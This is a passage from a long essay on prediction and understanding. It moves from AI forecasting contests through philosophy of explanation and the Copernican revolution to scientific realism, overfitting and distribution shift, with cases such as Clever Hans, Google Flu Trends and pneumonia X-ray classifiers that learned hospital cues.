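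Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with another of these companies, attributes much of the AIs' success to thoroughness. Human forecasters often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can use explicit historical base rates for almost every part of a forecast. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. On this account, the AIs win largely by applying the foxes' methods far more thoroughly.

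The contests don't yet show that AIs are better than the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the summer 2026 contest they won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant, and four of them finished ahead of every individual bot.

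A high score on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year before the essay and found that the AIs of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts consulted for the essay expected gradual improvement, and thought AIs were still behind the best human forecasters on such questions. The institute is now also testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with an election.

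The essay also describes a subject where the foxes' strategy has done badly. Human and AI forecasters have underestimated the progress of AI year after year, and in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. Some experts regard this as one large correlated error rather than a flaw in the method. Others suspect that historical base rates are a poor guide here, and that people who reasoned from a big idea, *scaling laws*, did better. Scaling laws are the finding that language models improve in a regular way as developers train them with more computing power. This is a causal fact in the sense used here because it describes what happens when developers change something, though it doesn't explain why the models improve.

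## Whether predictive success shows that a theory is true

A regression equation can predict well while leaving out real causes, but people rarely mistake it for a description of the world. By contrast, astronomers who said that the earth moves and physicists who said that light is a wave meant their theories as descriptions, and they offered good predictions as evidence that the descriptions were true. How strong is that evidence?

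### Explaining and predicting

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, argued that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. In their account, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws together with facts about the circumstances. The laws and facts must be true, and the laws must be necessary for the deduction.

Hempel and Oppenheim's first example is a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves more room inside, and then the mercury warms up and expands more than the glass did. Someone who knew beforehand how heat affects the glass and the mercury could have predicted the drop and the rise by the same deduction that explains them. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explaining and predicting differ only in a practical way, which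 depends on whether people already know that the event has happened. If they were right, anyone who predicted storms from true laws could also explain them.

Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the debate that followed, splits their thesis into two claims: that every explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every prediction deduced from laws could serve as an explanation. The barometer is a counterexample to the second claim. Even if a storm followed every sharp drop in the mercury, so that people could deduce the storm from the reading, the reading would not explain the storm. Similarly, sailors could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon long before Newton explained the connection.

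The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger contributed the best-known case. A flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length s when the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, and

s = h / tan θ.

With the sun at 30°, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow of 17.3 metres. The same law, h = s × tan θ, lets one deduce the pole's height (h) just as rigorously from the shadow's length (s) and the sun's angle (θ). But the pole explains the shadow, not the reverse. Interventions show the difference. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow to 13.9 metres, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its end doesn't change the pole.

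A deduction can also contain a law that has nothing to do with the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so it follows that he won't, but the pills are not the reason.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen doubted that the direction of explanation is a fact about the world. In a story he published in 1980, a nobleman chooses the height of a tower so that its shadow will fall on a particular terrace at sunset. Someone explaining why the tower is so tall could reasonably mention the shadow. The usual reply is that the height is explained by the nobleman's wish, which he had before he built the tower, so the explanation still runs from cause to effect.

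The claim that every explanation could have served as a prediction has held up better. Michael Scriven offered a counterexample in 1959: paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about 25% of them. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, but anyone asked in advance for a yes-or-no prediction should have said no. Salmon thinks this example defeats the claim only when the claim covers statistical explanations, since a deductive explanation always implies its conclusion. The example is even weaker in a game scored on probabilities, because a forecaster who knows who has untreated syphilis can assign those people a probability of 0.25 and everyone else 0.

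In 1965 Hempel himself discussed the white spots that appear inside a child's cheeks shortly before the measles rash. He still defended the claim that explanations are potential predictions, but he treated it as an open question whether predictions are also potential explanations. Most philosophers now think the barometer and flagpole examples show that they are not always.

### How circles predict planets

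Each of these examples involves one law. Planetary astronomy is a harder case because for centuries two complete and incompatible theories gave similar predictions.

Mars usually drifts eastwards against the stars, but about every two years it slows down, moves backwards for a couple of months and then moves eastwards again. In the second century Ptolemy accounted for this by having each planet travel round a small circle, the *epicycle*, whose centre travels round a larger circle, the *deferent*. When the planet is on the inner side of its epicycle, it moves backwards faster than the deferent carries it forwards. Ptolemy also placed the earth away from the deferent's centre. The epicycle's centre moves at a steady rate as seen from a third point, the *equant*, which is on the other side of the deferent's centre from the earth. The epicycle's centre therefore travels fastest where it is nearest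 the earth.

To predict where Mars will appear, an astronomer turns a line about the equant by the angle for that date and finds where it meets the deferent. The astronomer then places the epicycle there, moves Mars round it by the appropriate angle and reads off the direction from the earth. These steps are all geometry and don't require any idea of what moves Mars.

Ignoring the equant, and writing each point of the plane as a complex number, the planet's position at time t is

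z(t) = R e^(iωt) + r e^(iφt),

where R and r are the radii of the two circles and ω and φ their speeds of rotation. One can go on adding circles. The mathematics of Fourier series shows that enough of them, with suitable sizes, speeds and starting points, come as close as one likes to any continuous path that repeats itself. An ellipse with half-widths a and b needs only two, turning in opposite directions:

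a cos t + i b sin t = ½(a + b) e^(it) + ½(a − b) e^(−it).

Mars's orbit is so close to circular that the second circle would be only about 0.2% of the size of the first. These two circles give the shape of the orbit, but matching the planet's changing speed requires more circles, whose sizes decrease rapidly from one to the next.

If astronomers had added circles whenever a prediction failed, their success would have been poor evidence for the circles, because the method could have fitted almost anything. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, calls it a myth that they did this and that Copernicus replaced about eighty circles with thirty-four, as popular histories often claim. He recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, which medieval astronomers used to predict the planets' positions, and found Ptolemy's original design, with a single epicycle for each outer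 planet. Counting only the circles for positions along the zodiac, Ptolemy needed 15 and Copernicus 18. Astronomers in 1500 were therefore using a fairly rigid theory whose predictions could fail.

### Two systems, similar errors

In 1543 Copernicus put the sun at the centre and explained the backward motion of Mars by saying that the earth overtakes it. As far as directions in the sky are concerned, the change is mostly bookkeeping. As arrows in space,

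earth to Mars = (sun to Mars) − (sun to earth).

Both arrows on the right trace rough circles. If the first circle is a deferent and the second an epicycle, this is roughly Ptolemy's theory of Mars. Gingerich (2011) notes in *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it* that the earth's orbit is two thirds the size of Mars's, and that Ptolemy's epicycle for Mars is two thirds the size of its deferent.

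The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, who made the most precise observations before the telescope, recorded how far each system's predictions were from what he saw. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* collects 301 of these comparisons for longitude, the position along the zodiac.

| | Comparisons | Ptolemy closer | Copernicus closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 59 | 7 | 51 |
| Jupiter | 43 | 7 | 35 |
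| Saturn | 46 | 16 | 30 |
| Mercury | 32 | 11 | 20 |
| Venus | 30 | 19 | 11 |
| Moon | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Sun | 73 | 54 | 15 |
| All | 301 | 122 | 172 |

The other seven were ties. Copernicus was closer in 57% of cases overall and in most comparisons for the outer planets. But Ptolemy was usually closer for the sun and for the latitudes of the outer planets (their distance north or south of the sun's path), where he was better in 84 of 132 comparisons. Many of the observations come from runs of neighbouring nights, so they are far from independent. The Copernican tables were also about three centuries newer than the Alfonsine ones, and some of their advantage may come from fresher measurements rather than from placing the sun at the centre.

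The largest errors in the Copernican and Alfonsine tables were about the same size. In August 1593 Tycho found Mars more than 4° from its Copernican position and more than 5° from its Alfonsine position, in opposite directions. For comparison, the full moon is about half a degree wide. Someone who judged the theories by these errors alone would have had little reason to believe that the earth moves.

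Tycho did look for a prediction on which the systems of Ptolemy and Copernicus differed. In the usual version of Ptolemy's system, Mars never comes closer to the earth than the sun does, while in Copernicus's it comes to half that distance. Tycho tried to measure the distance from the slight shift in Mars's position between evening and morning, as the earth's rotation (or the sky's) changed his line of sight. Gingerich explains that this was hopeless with the naked eye, because the sun is 20 times farther away than astronomers thought, which made the shift much smaller than they expected. In 1587 Tycho got the Copernican answer anyway, because he had used a faulty table to correct for the bending of light in the atmosphere. He later found the mistake and stopped mentioning the result.

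Even a good measurement wouldn't have shown that the earth moves. Tycho preferred a third system, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles a motionless earth. The distances between earth, sun and planets are the same in this system as in the Copernican one, so no observation of planetary positions could distinguish the two systems. James Bradley found evidence that did in the 1720s, when he observed that the stars appear to shift slightly over the year, as they would if the earth moved.

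### What Kepler's tables gained

Johannes Kepler joined Tycho in 1600 and first modelled Mars's orbit with an off-centre circle and an equant, as Ptolemy had. He let the circle's centre lie anywhere on the line between the sun and the equant. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026) shows that longitudes fit best when the centre's distances from the sun and the equant are in the ratio 5:3, while latitudes fit best when the distances are equal, so no single circle fits both best.

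Kepler's model was close to the 5:3 version. It gave Mars's longitudes as seen from the sun to within about 2 minutes of arc (a thirtieth of a degree), roughly as accurately as Tycho could observe them. Kepler had fitted the model to predict longitudes, and it failed only on quantities outside that prediction game. He knew it was false because it put Mars at the wrong distances, but he kept using it to calculate longitudes and called it his vicarious, or substitute, hypothesis.

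When Kepler made the two distances equal, the longitudes went wrong by up to 8 minutes. He trusted Tycho's observations too much to accept that, and after trying several ovals he settled on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. By Gingerich's account, correcting the earth's orbit reduced the largest errors in Mars's predicted position in the sky from nearly 5° to about 0.5°, and the ellipse reduced them to about 2 minutes, some 150 times smaller than at the start. Historians disagree about the credit for this improvement. By a rival calculation, about 4 of the original 5 degrees came from a wrong value for the direction of the far end of Mars's orbit, an error that Tycho and his assistant Longomontanus had apparently corrected before Kepler arrived.

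Kepler corrected the earth's orbit because he believed that the sun drives the planets. In Copernicus's system only the earth moved at a constant speed. Kepler thought it must speed up when it is closer to the sun. So thinking about causes helped him predict, but his physics was wrong, since he knew nothing of inertia and supposed that something had to keep pushing the planets. His correspondent David Fabricius reported that a set of circles fit the observations as well as the ellipse did. Kepler rejected this model because he saw no physical reason for it.

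Later physics supported Kepler's preference, though the observations of Mars had not. Newton derived the ellipse from a law of gravitation that also applies to comets, tides and falling stones, and nobody has derived Fabricius's circles from any such law. The same question now arises about neural networks trained on orbits.

### Would success be a miracle?

The theologian Andreas Osiander wrote an anonymous preface to Copernicus's book, advising readers not to worry about whether the earth really moved. He argued that nobody could know the true causes of the heavenly motions, so astronomers could adopt any hypothesis that gave the right positions.

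Scientific realists reject this attitude, at least for mature and successful theories. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave their most famous argument, that only realism keeps the success of science from being a miracle. If nothing much like electrons existed, it would be an astonishing coincidence that calculations about them match measurements to many decimal places. The best explanation of this accuracy is that the theory is at least roughly true.

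Colin Howson objected in 2000 that this argument leaves out base rates. Suppose that true theories always pass a certain test, that only 5% of false theories pass it, and that 1% of the theories people propose are true. Out of 10,000 theories, the 100 true ones pass and so do 495 false ones, so a theory that passes has only a 17% chance of being true. A positive test for a rare disease is often wrong for the same reason. Realists reply that scientists don't pick theories at random, and that background knowledge rules out most of the false ones before anybody tests them. That is plausible, but it means that the reason to believe a successful theory is partly this background knowledge and not just its predictive success.

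Van Fraassen offered a different explanation of predictive success, one that doesn't require theories to be true. Scientists throw out theories that predict badly, so the ones we have predict well. In the same way, a mouse runs from a cat because mice that didn't run left few descendants, and we needn't suppose that it understands anything about cats.

Selection explains why scientists hold successful theories, but not why any particular theory succeeds. Peter Lipton compared it to a club that admits only people with red hair. The rule explains why all the members have red hair, but not why a member named Arthur has red hair. Selection by itself also can't explain why a theory keeps succeeding. If 1,024 people guess ten coin tosses, we should expect one of them to get all ten right, but that person's next guess will be no more likely to be right than anyone else's. Theories that survived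 by luck would start to fail as soon as people tested them on something new, and the best theories don't. Van Fraassen's answer is that the surviving theories describe real regularities in what we observe. This seems right, but the realist will ask why a theory about unobservable things should get those regularities right.

Van Fraassen sees no need to answer. In his view science aims only at *empirical adequacy*, which a theory has if everything it implies about observable things, past, present and future, is true. Someone can accept a theory and work with it while suspending judgment about whether the rest of it is true. Critics object that the line between observable and unobservable is arbitrary, since people see through windows, spectacles and microscopes, and it's hard to say where seeing stops. Van Fraassen grants that the line is vague but thinks there are clear cases on both sides.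 We could see Jupiter's moons with our own eyes if we travelled there, but we could not see an electron from anywhere.

Empirical adequacy requires far more than a good predictive record so far. But it concerns only what actually happens, so a theory that says pushing down a barometer's mercury causes a storm could be empirically adequate if nobody ever pushed it down. Someone who wants to act on a theory therefore needs more than the empirical adequacy van Fraassen asks of science.

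### Successful theories that were false

In 1981 Larry Laudan attacked Putnam's argument by listing a dozen theories that had been successful in their day but that scientists now reject. The list includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, phlogiston (a substance that burning was supposed to release), caloric (a fluid that was supposed to be heat) and the ether that was supposed to carry light. If so many successful theories were badly wrong about what exists, success can't be a reliable sign of truth.

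Realists answer that Laudan's standard for success was too low. Doctors could describe almost any illness as an imbalance of humours after the fact, and the theory predicted little that anyone could check. But some false theories meet a stricter standard, including the caloric theory of heat and the ether theory, which has an even better record. Newton's formula for the speed of sound gave an answer about 15% too low. In the early nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace corrected it by supposing that a sound wave squeezes air too fast for its caloric to escape, so the air heats up and becomes springier. Air does heat up in that way, but there is no caloric.

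In 1989 John Worrall proposed that what survives a change of theory is its mathematical structure, even when scientists give up its account of what the world is made of. His main example is Augustin Fresnel, who in the 1820s derived equations for how much light a surface such as glass reflects. Fresnel thought of light as vibrations in a mechanical ether. For light that vibrates in the plane of the incoming and reflected rays, his equation for the strength of the reflection is

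reflected / incoming = tan(i − r) / tan(i + r),

where i is the angle at which the light arrives and r is the angle at which it continues inside the glass, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. When i and r add up to 90°, tan(i + r) becomes infinite and the reflection disappears. For ordinary glass this happens at about 56°. Four decades later James Clerk Maxwell described light as a changing electromagnetic field, and exactly the same equations follow from his theory. Fresnel was wrong about what vibrates and right about how the vibrations relate to each other. Worrall argued that this accounts for Fresnel's success without a miracle, and also for Laudan's list.

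Equations rarely survive so neatly. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, survives in Einstein's theory only as an approximation for weak gravity and low speeds. Worrall accepts this and thinks approximate survival is enough. A more serious objection, which Kyle Stanford has raised against several versions of realism, is that people can identify the surviving part of a theory only in hindsight. Physicists of Fresnel's time, and later Maxwell, thought waves without a medium made no sense, and would probably have named the ether as the part most certain to last.

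Worrall's example suggests a rough test people can apply in advance by asking which parts of a theory its successful predictions depended on. Changing the angle of the light or the kind of glass tests Fresnel's equations directly, and the equations gave the right answers. The ether's existence mattered for other questions, such as whether the earth's motion through it would affect the measured speed of light. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for that effect in 1887 and didn't find it.

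### Predicting and fitting

Many scientists and philosophers think a theory deserves more credit for predicting something new than for fitting what people already knew. The standard example is again Fresnel, who submitted his wave theory of light to a competition of the French Academy of Sciences in 1818. One of the judges, Siméon-Denis Poisson, believed that light consists of particles. He worked out that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc, as bright as if the disc were not there, which Fresnel had missed. Light travels the same distance from every point on the disc's edge to the centre of the shadow, so the waves should arrive in step and reinforce each other. Poisson apparently thought this consequence refuted the theory. Another judge, François Arago, tried the experiment and saw the spot, and Fresnel won the prize.

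It is not obvious why it should matter whether people observed the spot before or after Fresnel proposed his theory, since the logical relation between the theory and the spot is the same either way. Two astronomers had in fact reported such a spot a century earlier, but people had forgotten about it. Worrall also argues that the judges' report gave the spot no more weight than Fresnel's calculations for known patterns of light and shadow. In 1915 Einstein showed that his theory of gravitation accounts for a slow turning of Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years, and physicists took this as powerful support. The important question seems to be whether the theorist used the fact in building the theory, and neither Fresnel nor Einstein had adjusted anything to get these results.

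Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explained in 2004 why successful prediction should count in a theory's favor. They imagine two scientists, Penny and Annie. Penny builds a theory from half of the data and uses it to predict the other half correctly. Annie builds hers from all the data. If Annie's theory has enough adjustable parts, it may fit well because it has absorbed the noise in those measurements, which is called *overfitting*. Penny's theory can't have absorbed the noise in the second half of the data, because she didn't use that half to build it.

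To see how large the danger is, suppose someone uses least squares to fit an equation to 20 measurements with a noise variance of 1, and that two adjustable numbers are enough to describe the true relationship.

| Adjustable numbers | Average squared error on the data used | On new measurements at the same points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Fitting an equation with k adjustable numbers to n measurements lowers its error on those measurements by k/n and raises its error on new data by the same amount. Each unnecessary number therefore makes the equation fit the old data better but predict new data less accurately. The same would apply to an astronomer who kept adding circles to a model of planetary motion.

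Hitchcock and Sober therefore treat successful prediction as a sign of a good theory, with no special merit of its own. If we know that Annie guarded against overfitting, for instance with a statistical penalty for each adjustable number, her theory may deserve more trust than Penny's, because Annie used twice as much data. We rely on predictions when we can't check how someone arrived at a theory, which is nearly always.

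This argument gives us reason to expect accurate predictions, but little reason to think the theory is true. A theory that hasn't overfitted will probably do well on more data of the same kind, but the equation that predicts best may be false, as in Shmueli's example of the omitted cause. Predictions of a different kind of phenomenon support Putnam's argument better. Fresnel had fitted his theory to the fringes at the edges of shadows, and Poisson derived from it a spot in the middle of a shadow. Knowing that the theory hadn't fitted noise in the fringe measurements wouldn't by itself give anyone reason to expect the spot. But even this success supported the wave equations much more than it supported the ether.

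### Does understanding require truth?

If successful theories are often false, the people who use them may not understand what they are predicting. Many philosophers say that understanding is *factive*, meaning that a false account, however coherent, can't help anyone understand why something happens.

Catherine Elgin thinks this standard would rule out much of science. To explain how gases behave, physicists use a model in which molecules have no size and don't attract each other, though no such gas exists. She calls assumptions like these felicitous falsehoods, because they make important features of real gases easier to see. She also points out that Copernicus understood planetary motion better than Ptolemy did, and Kepler better than Copernicus, though all three theories contain falsehoods. That progress is hard to describe if only true theories can provide understanding.

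Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an intelligible theory of it, one whose consequences they can recognise roughly without doing the full calculation. In 2017 he and Victor Gijsbers proposed that the theory need not be true but must be effective, meaning that it reliably leads to correct predictions, working technology or fruitful new ideas. By this standard, chemists who believed in phlogiston understood something. They knew that heating a metal's ash with charcoal would give back the metal, and they explained this by saying that the charcoal returned the phlogiston the metal had lost.

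Defenders of factive accounts have answers to both. Michael Strevens argues that the false assumptions in the gas model convey the truth that the size of molecules makes almost no difference to how pressure depends on volume. Others require only that an account's central claims be true, or nearly true, and allow less central ones to be false. This requirement fits Kepler's case quite well. Phlogiston theory is a harder case, because its central claim was that phlogiston exists.

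If understanding is the ability to answer questions beyond the one scored, much of this dispute becomes a matter of degree. The phlogiston chemists could correctly predict the effect of adding charcoal, but would have been wrong if they had predicted the weight of a burned metal, which increases when the theory suggests it should fall. Their theory gave them some understanding, and listing the questions it answers correctly shows roughly how much. But effectiveness alone is too weak a requirement if correct predictions are enough to satisfy it, because the barometer reader also predicts reliably.

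Emily Sullivan applied the question to machine learning in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022). She argues that *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to be about, limits what scientists can understand from a neural network more than opacity does. A network is opaque in the sense that nobody can follow how its millions of numbers produce an answer. Many people assume that this prevents scientists from gaining understanding, but scientists often use computer models without knowing every detail of the program.

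Sullivan compares two image classifiers. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles, and doctors already have plenty of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous. The other was supposed to identify people's sexual orientation from photographs on a dating website. Its developers suggested that it had picked up effects of prenatal hormones on face shape, while critics pointed to glasses, grooming and camera angles. The networks are equally opaque, but only the skin cancer classifier relies on a link that is well supported by evidence, so she thinks doctors can gain some understanding from it.

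Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in 2022 that this understanding is rather thin. The evidence that a mole's appearance matters came from medicine, and a doctor who can't tell which features the network uses learns little from it about why one mole is dangerous and another is not. Their objection seems right about explanation, but Sullivan's point also holds, because knowing how the network works would not be enough either. If researchers found that the second classifier responds to jaw width, they would still need evidence from outside the network to know whether this reflects hormones or the angle at which people hold their phones.

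## What happens to a cue when conditions change

A link between a cue and an outcome can be well established and still break later. Suppose the barometer stops responding to air pressure and its readings change at random, although it reads low as often as before. A forecaster who doesn't notice will still announce a storm probability of 0.723 after a low reading and 0.115 otherwise. Storms now come on 31% of days whatever the barometer reads, so the forecaster's expected Brier score is

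0.214 + 0.32 × (0.723 − 0.31)² + 0.68 × (0.115 − 0.31)² = 0.294.

The working barometer improves on the base rate's score of 0.214 by 0.080, and the broken one, whose readings are noise, does worse than the base rate by 0.080. The two amounts are equal because each is the average squared distance between the forecasts and the base rate. So if a barometer sometimes fails and nobody can tell when, trusting it still beats the base rate as long as it works on more than half of days.

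A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which someone fitted a predictor and those in which they use it. How much it matters depends on which mechanism has changed. The barometer reader relies on two mechanisms, the one by which pressure moves the mercury and the one by which it brings storms. A forecaster who knows the pressure relies only on the second. In the table, one thing changes while all the forecasters keep announcing their old probabilities.

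| What changes | Base rate | Barometer reading | Air pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.214 | 0.133 | 0.111 |
| Low pressure comes on 10% of days, not 30% | 0.161 | 0.118 | 0.097 |
| The barometer reads at random | 0.214 | 0.294 | 0.111 |
| Storms follow low pressure with probability 0.3, not 0.8 | 0.157 | 0.191 | 0.201 |

When low pressure becomes rarer, a low reading is more often a false alarm, so the barometer reader's probabilities are slightly wrong. This worsens the score by only 0.003, and the barometer remains far better than the base rate. In the last row, low pressure itself has a weaker effect, as it might in a drier region. A cause, like a cue, is only as reliable as the mechanism that links it to the outcome. The forecaster who knows the cause now does worst of the three, because that forecaster made the most confident predictions from it.

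Conditions can change for outside reasons or because people act on the forecast. Both kinds of change are most dangerous when a predictor relies on a *shortcut*, a cue that works on the data used to fit and test the predictor but fails elsewhere. An ordinary test can't reveal a shortcut because it uses the same kind of data, so finding one requires someone to separate the cue from the outcome, on purpose or by accident.

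### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans answered von Osten's questions by tapping a hoof. The philosopher and psychologist Carl Stumpf assembled 13 experts to investigate, and they found no evidence of trickery, according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*. They were right, since von Osten believed Hans could do arithmetic and wasn't signalling on purpose.

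The people who questioned Hans usually knew the answers, so an observer couldn't tell whether the horse was working out the answer or getting it from them. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst therefore tried questions whose answers the questioner didn't know. Horse Journals reports that Hans was right 89% of the time when von Osten knew the answer and Hans could see him, but only 6% of the time when von Osten didn't know. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst explained that people unknowingly made a tiny movement when the horse reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when he saw it.

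Pfungst also took the horse's place, tapping with his hand while other people thought of numbers and stopping when he saw their faces change. According to the podcast Skeptoid, he could read all but two of 25 people, and Hans couldn't read one of those two either. This is good evidence that the movements were enough to produce the horse's results.

Von Osten objected that Hans could tell when people didn't know the answer, lost respect for them and refused to cooperate. The 6% figure alone can't rule this out. But he was already granting that Hans was reading people, and his argument doesn't explain why Pfungst could find the right numbers in the same way without doing any arithmetic.

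### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched a service that used search queries to estimate how many Americans were seeing doctors about flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the real figures, but about two weeks late. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC and kept the terms that matched best. With so many candidates, some will match by chance or because they follow the same seasons as flu. The engineers had to remove terms about high-school basketball, for example, which matched because Americans also play it in winter.

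Google Flu Trends completely missed the 2009 H1N1 flu outbreak, which came outside the usual season, according to Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*. This would be expected if some of the remaining search terms tracked winter rather than flu. Google revised the model, which then overestimated flu. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) analysed these later errors and found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, as quoted in BuzzFeed News' *What If Google Can't Predict Flu Outbreaks?* According to the paper, *Nature* reported in February 2013 that Google was predicting more than double the CDC's proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness. Lazer put the error at that winter's peak at 130%.

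People search for flu symptoms because they are ill, but also because they have read about flu in the news or the search engine suggested the words. Google changed its search page during these years, and such changes can alter what people type even if the number of flu cases stays the same. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these contributed, because Google didn't publish the list of search terms.

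The searches still contained useful information. Lazer and colleagues found that a forecast combining Google's estimates with the CDC's older figures, and continually readjusting their weights, did substantially better than either source alone. An error that goes in the same direction for 100 weeks out of 108 is easy to correct by comparing each estimate with the official figure when it arrives. The search terms were a fragile cue, but they caused so much damage only because the service didn't keep checking its estimates against the official figures.

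### X-rays that identify the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports on neural networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays. The study used 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

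They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had these results on images that were not in its training data.

| Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
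| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the two hospitals together than on either one alone. On the combined images, it could improve its score by recognising the hospital. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH, so a rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for both hospitals. Useful clues included the labels that technicians place on an X-ray to show left and right.

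To test the explanation, the researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. A network trained on a group with equal pneumonia rates at the two hospitals did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from those two hospitals. A network trained on a group where one hospital had ten times the other's rate did better than the first on new images from the two hospitals, but this advantage disappeared in Indiana.

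The hospital was a reasonable cue to use in the prediction game, because patients at Mount Sinai were more likely to have pneumonia. A doctor who knew nothing else would be right to use that fact. The cue becomes a problem if someone takes the AUC of 0.931 as a measure of how well the network detects pneumonia in an image, or expects the same performance elsewhere. The Indiana results are also imprecise, since only 39 images from there showed pneumonia, and the AUC of 0.815 has a confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained at only one of the two hospitals showed no significant drop in Indiana.

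The COVID-19 pandemic produced many more examples, because researchers in a hurry often took images of infected patients from one collection and images of healthy people from another. In 2021 Alex DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks trained to detect COVID-19 from such images relied on cues such as text markers and the patient's position. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues found that networks were accurate on images from sources they had trained on but performed poorly on images from new ones.

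These networks are now old, but a more powerful network trained on the same images could use the same cues. The difficulty remained in late 2024. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of patients from a single institution, collected over overlapping periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on its original set and 0.67 on the other. The drop shows that test conditions can differ even within one hospital, but it doesn't prove that the classifier used a shortcut, since the disease and the patients also changed during the pandemic.

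### Searching for relations that hold everywhere

One response is to look for predictors whose relation to the outcome has already stayed the same through some changes in conditions. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a method for finding causes, now called invariant causal prediction. It uses records from several *environments*, such as different places, periods or experiments. For every possible set of predictors, the researcher tests whether the outcome depends on them in the same way in every environment, and keeps the sets that pass. The researcher then identifies as causes only the predictors that appear in every passing set.

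Suppose there are three weather stations. Station A has a working barometer. Station B has a broken one that reads at random. Station C has a working barometer, but low pressure occurs there on only 10% of days. The table gives the chance of a storm at each station, depending on what a person knows.

| What the forecaster knows | Station A | Station B | Station C | Same everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
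| Nothing | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.17 | No |
| The reading is low | 0.723 | 0.31 | 0.575 | No |
| The pressure is low | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Both are low | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |

The only sets of predictors that pass are pressure alone and pressure together with the reading. Pressure is the only predictor in both, so the method identifies it as a cause of storms and leaves out the reading. Without station C, the empty set would also pass, because the base rate is 0.31 at both other stations. No predictor would then be in every passing set, so the method would identify no causes. This happens when the environments differ too little to show which predictors are causes.

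If the same mechanism produces the outcome in every environment, the set of the outcome's direct causes will always pass. Any variable that appears in every passing set must therefore be a direct cause. With limited data, a statistical test may reject the true set by accident, but the researcher can limit this risk to, say, 5%, and the chance of naming a false cause is then also at most 5%.

The method makes the demanding assumption that nothing changes the outcome's own mechanism from one environment to another. An unrecorded common cause of the outcome and its predictors can also prevent the true causes from passing the test. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, say that the resulting list is often empty or very short, either for this reason or because the environments are too alike. With 25 predictors,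 there are also more than 33 million sets to test. Even if a relation has held in every old environment, data from those environments alone can't show that it will hold in a new one.

The argument for relying on such relations is about worst cases. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove that if an adversary may choose the new conditions, the best strategy is to use only predictors whose relation to the outcome stays the same. An adversary could reverse any other cue, and the more a forecaster relied on it, the worse the forecasts would be. (Theorems about agents that succeed under a wide enough range of shifts go further and conclude that such agents must have learned a causal model.)

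### Invariance in neural networks

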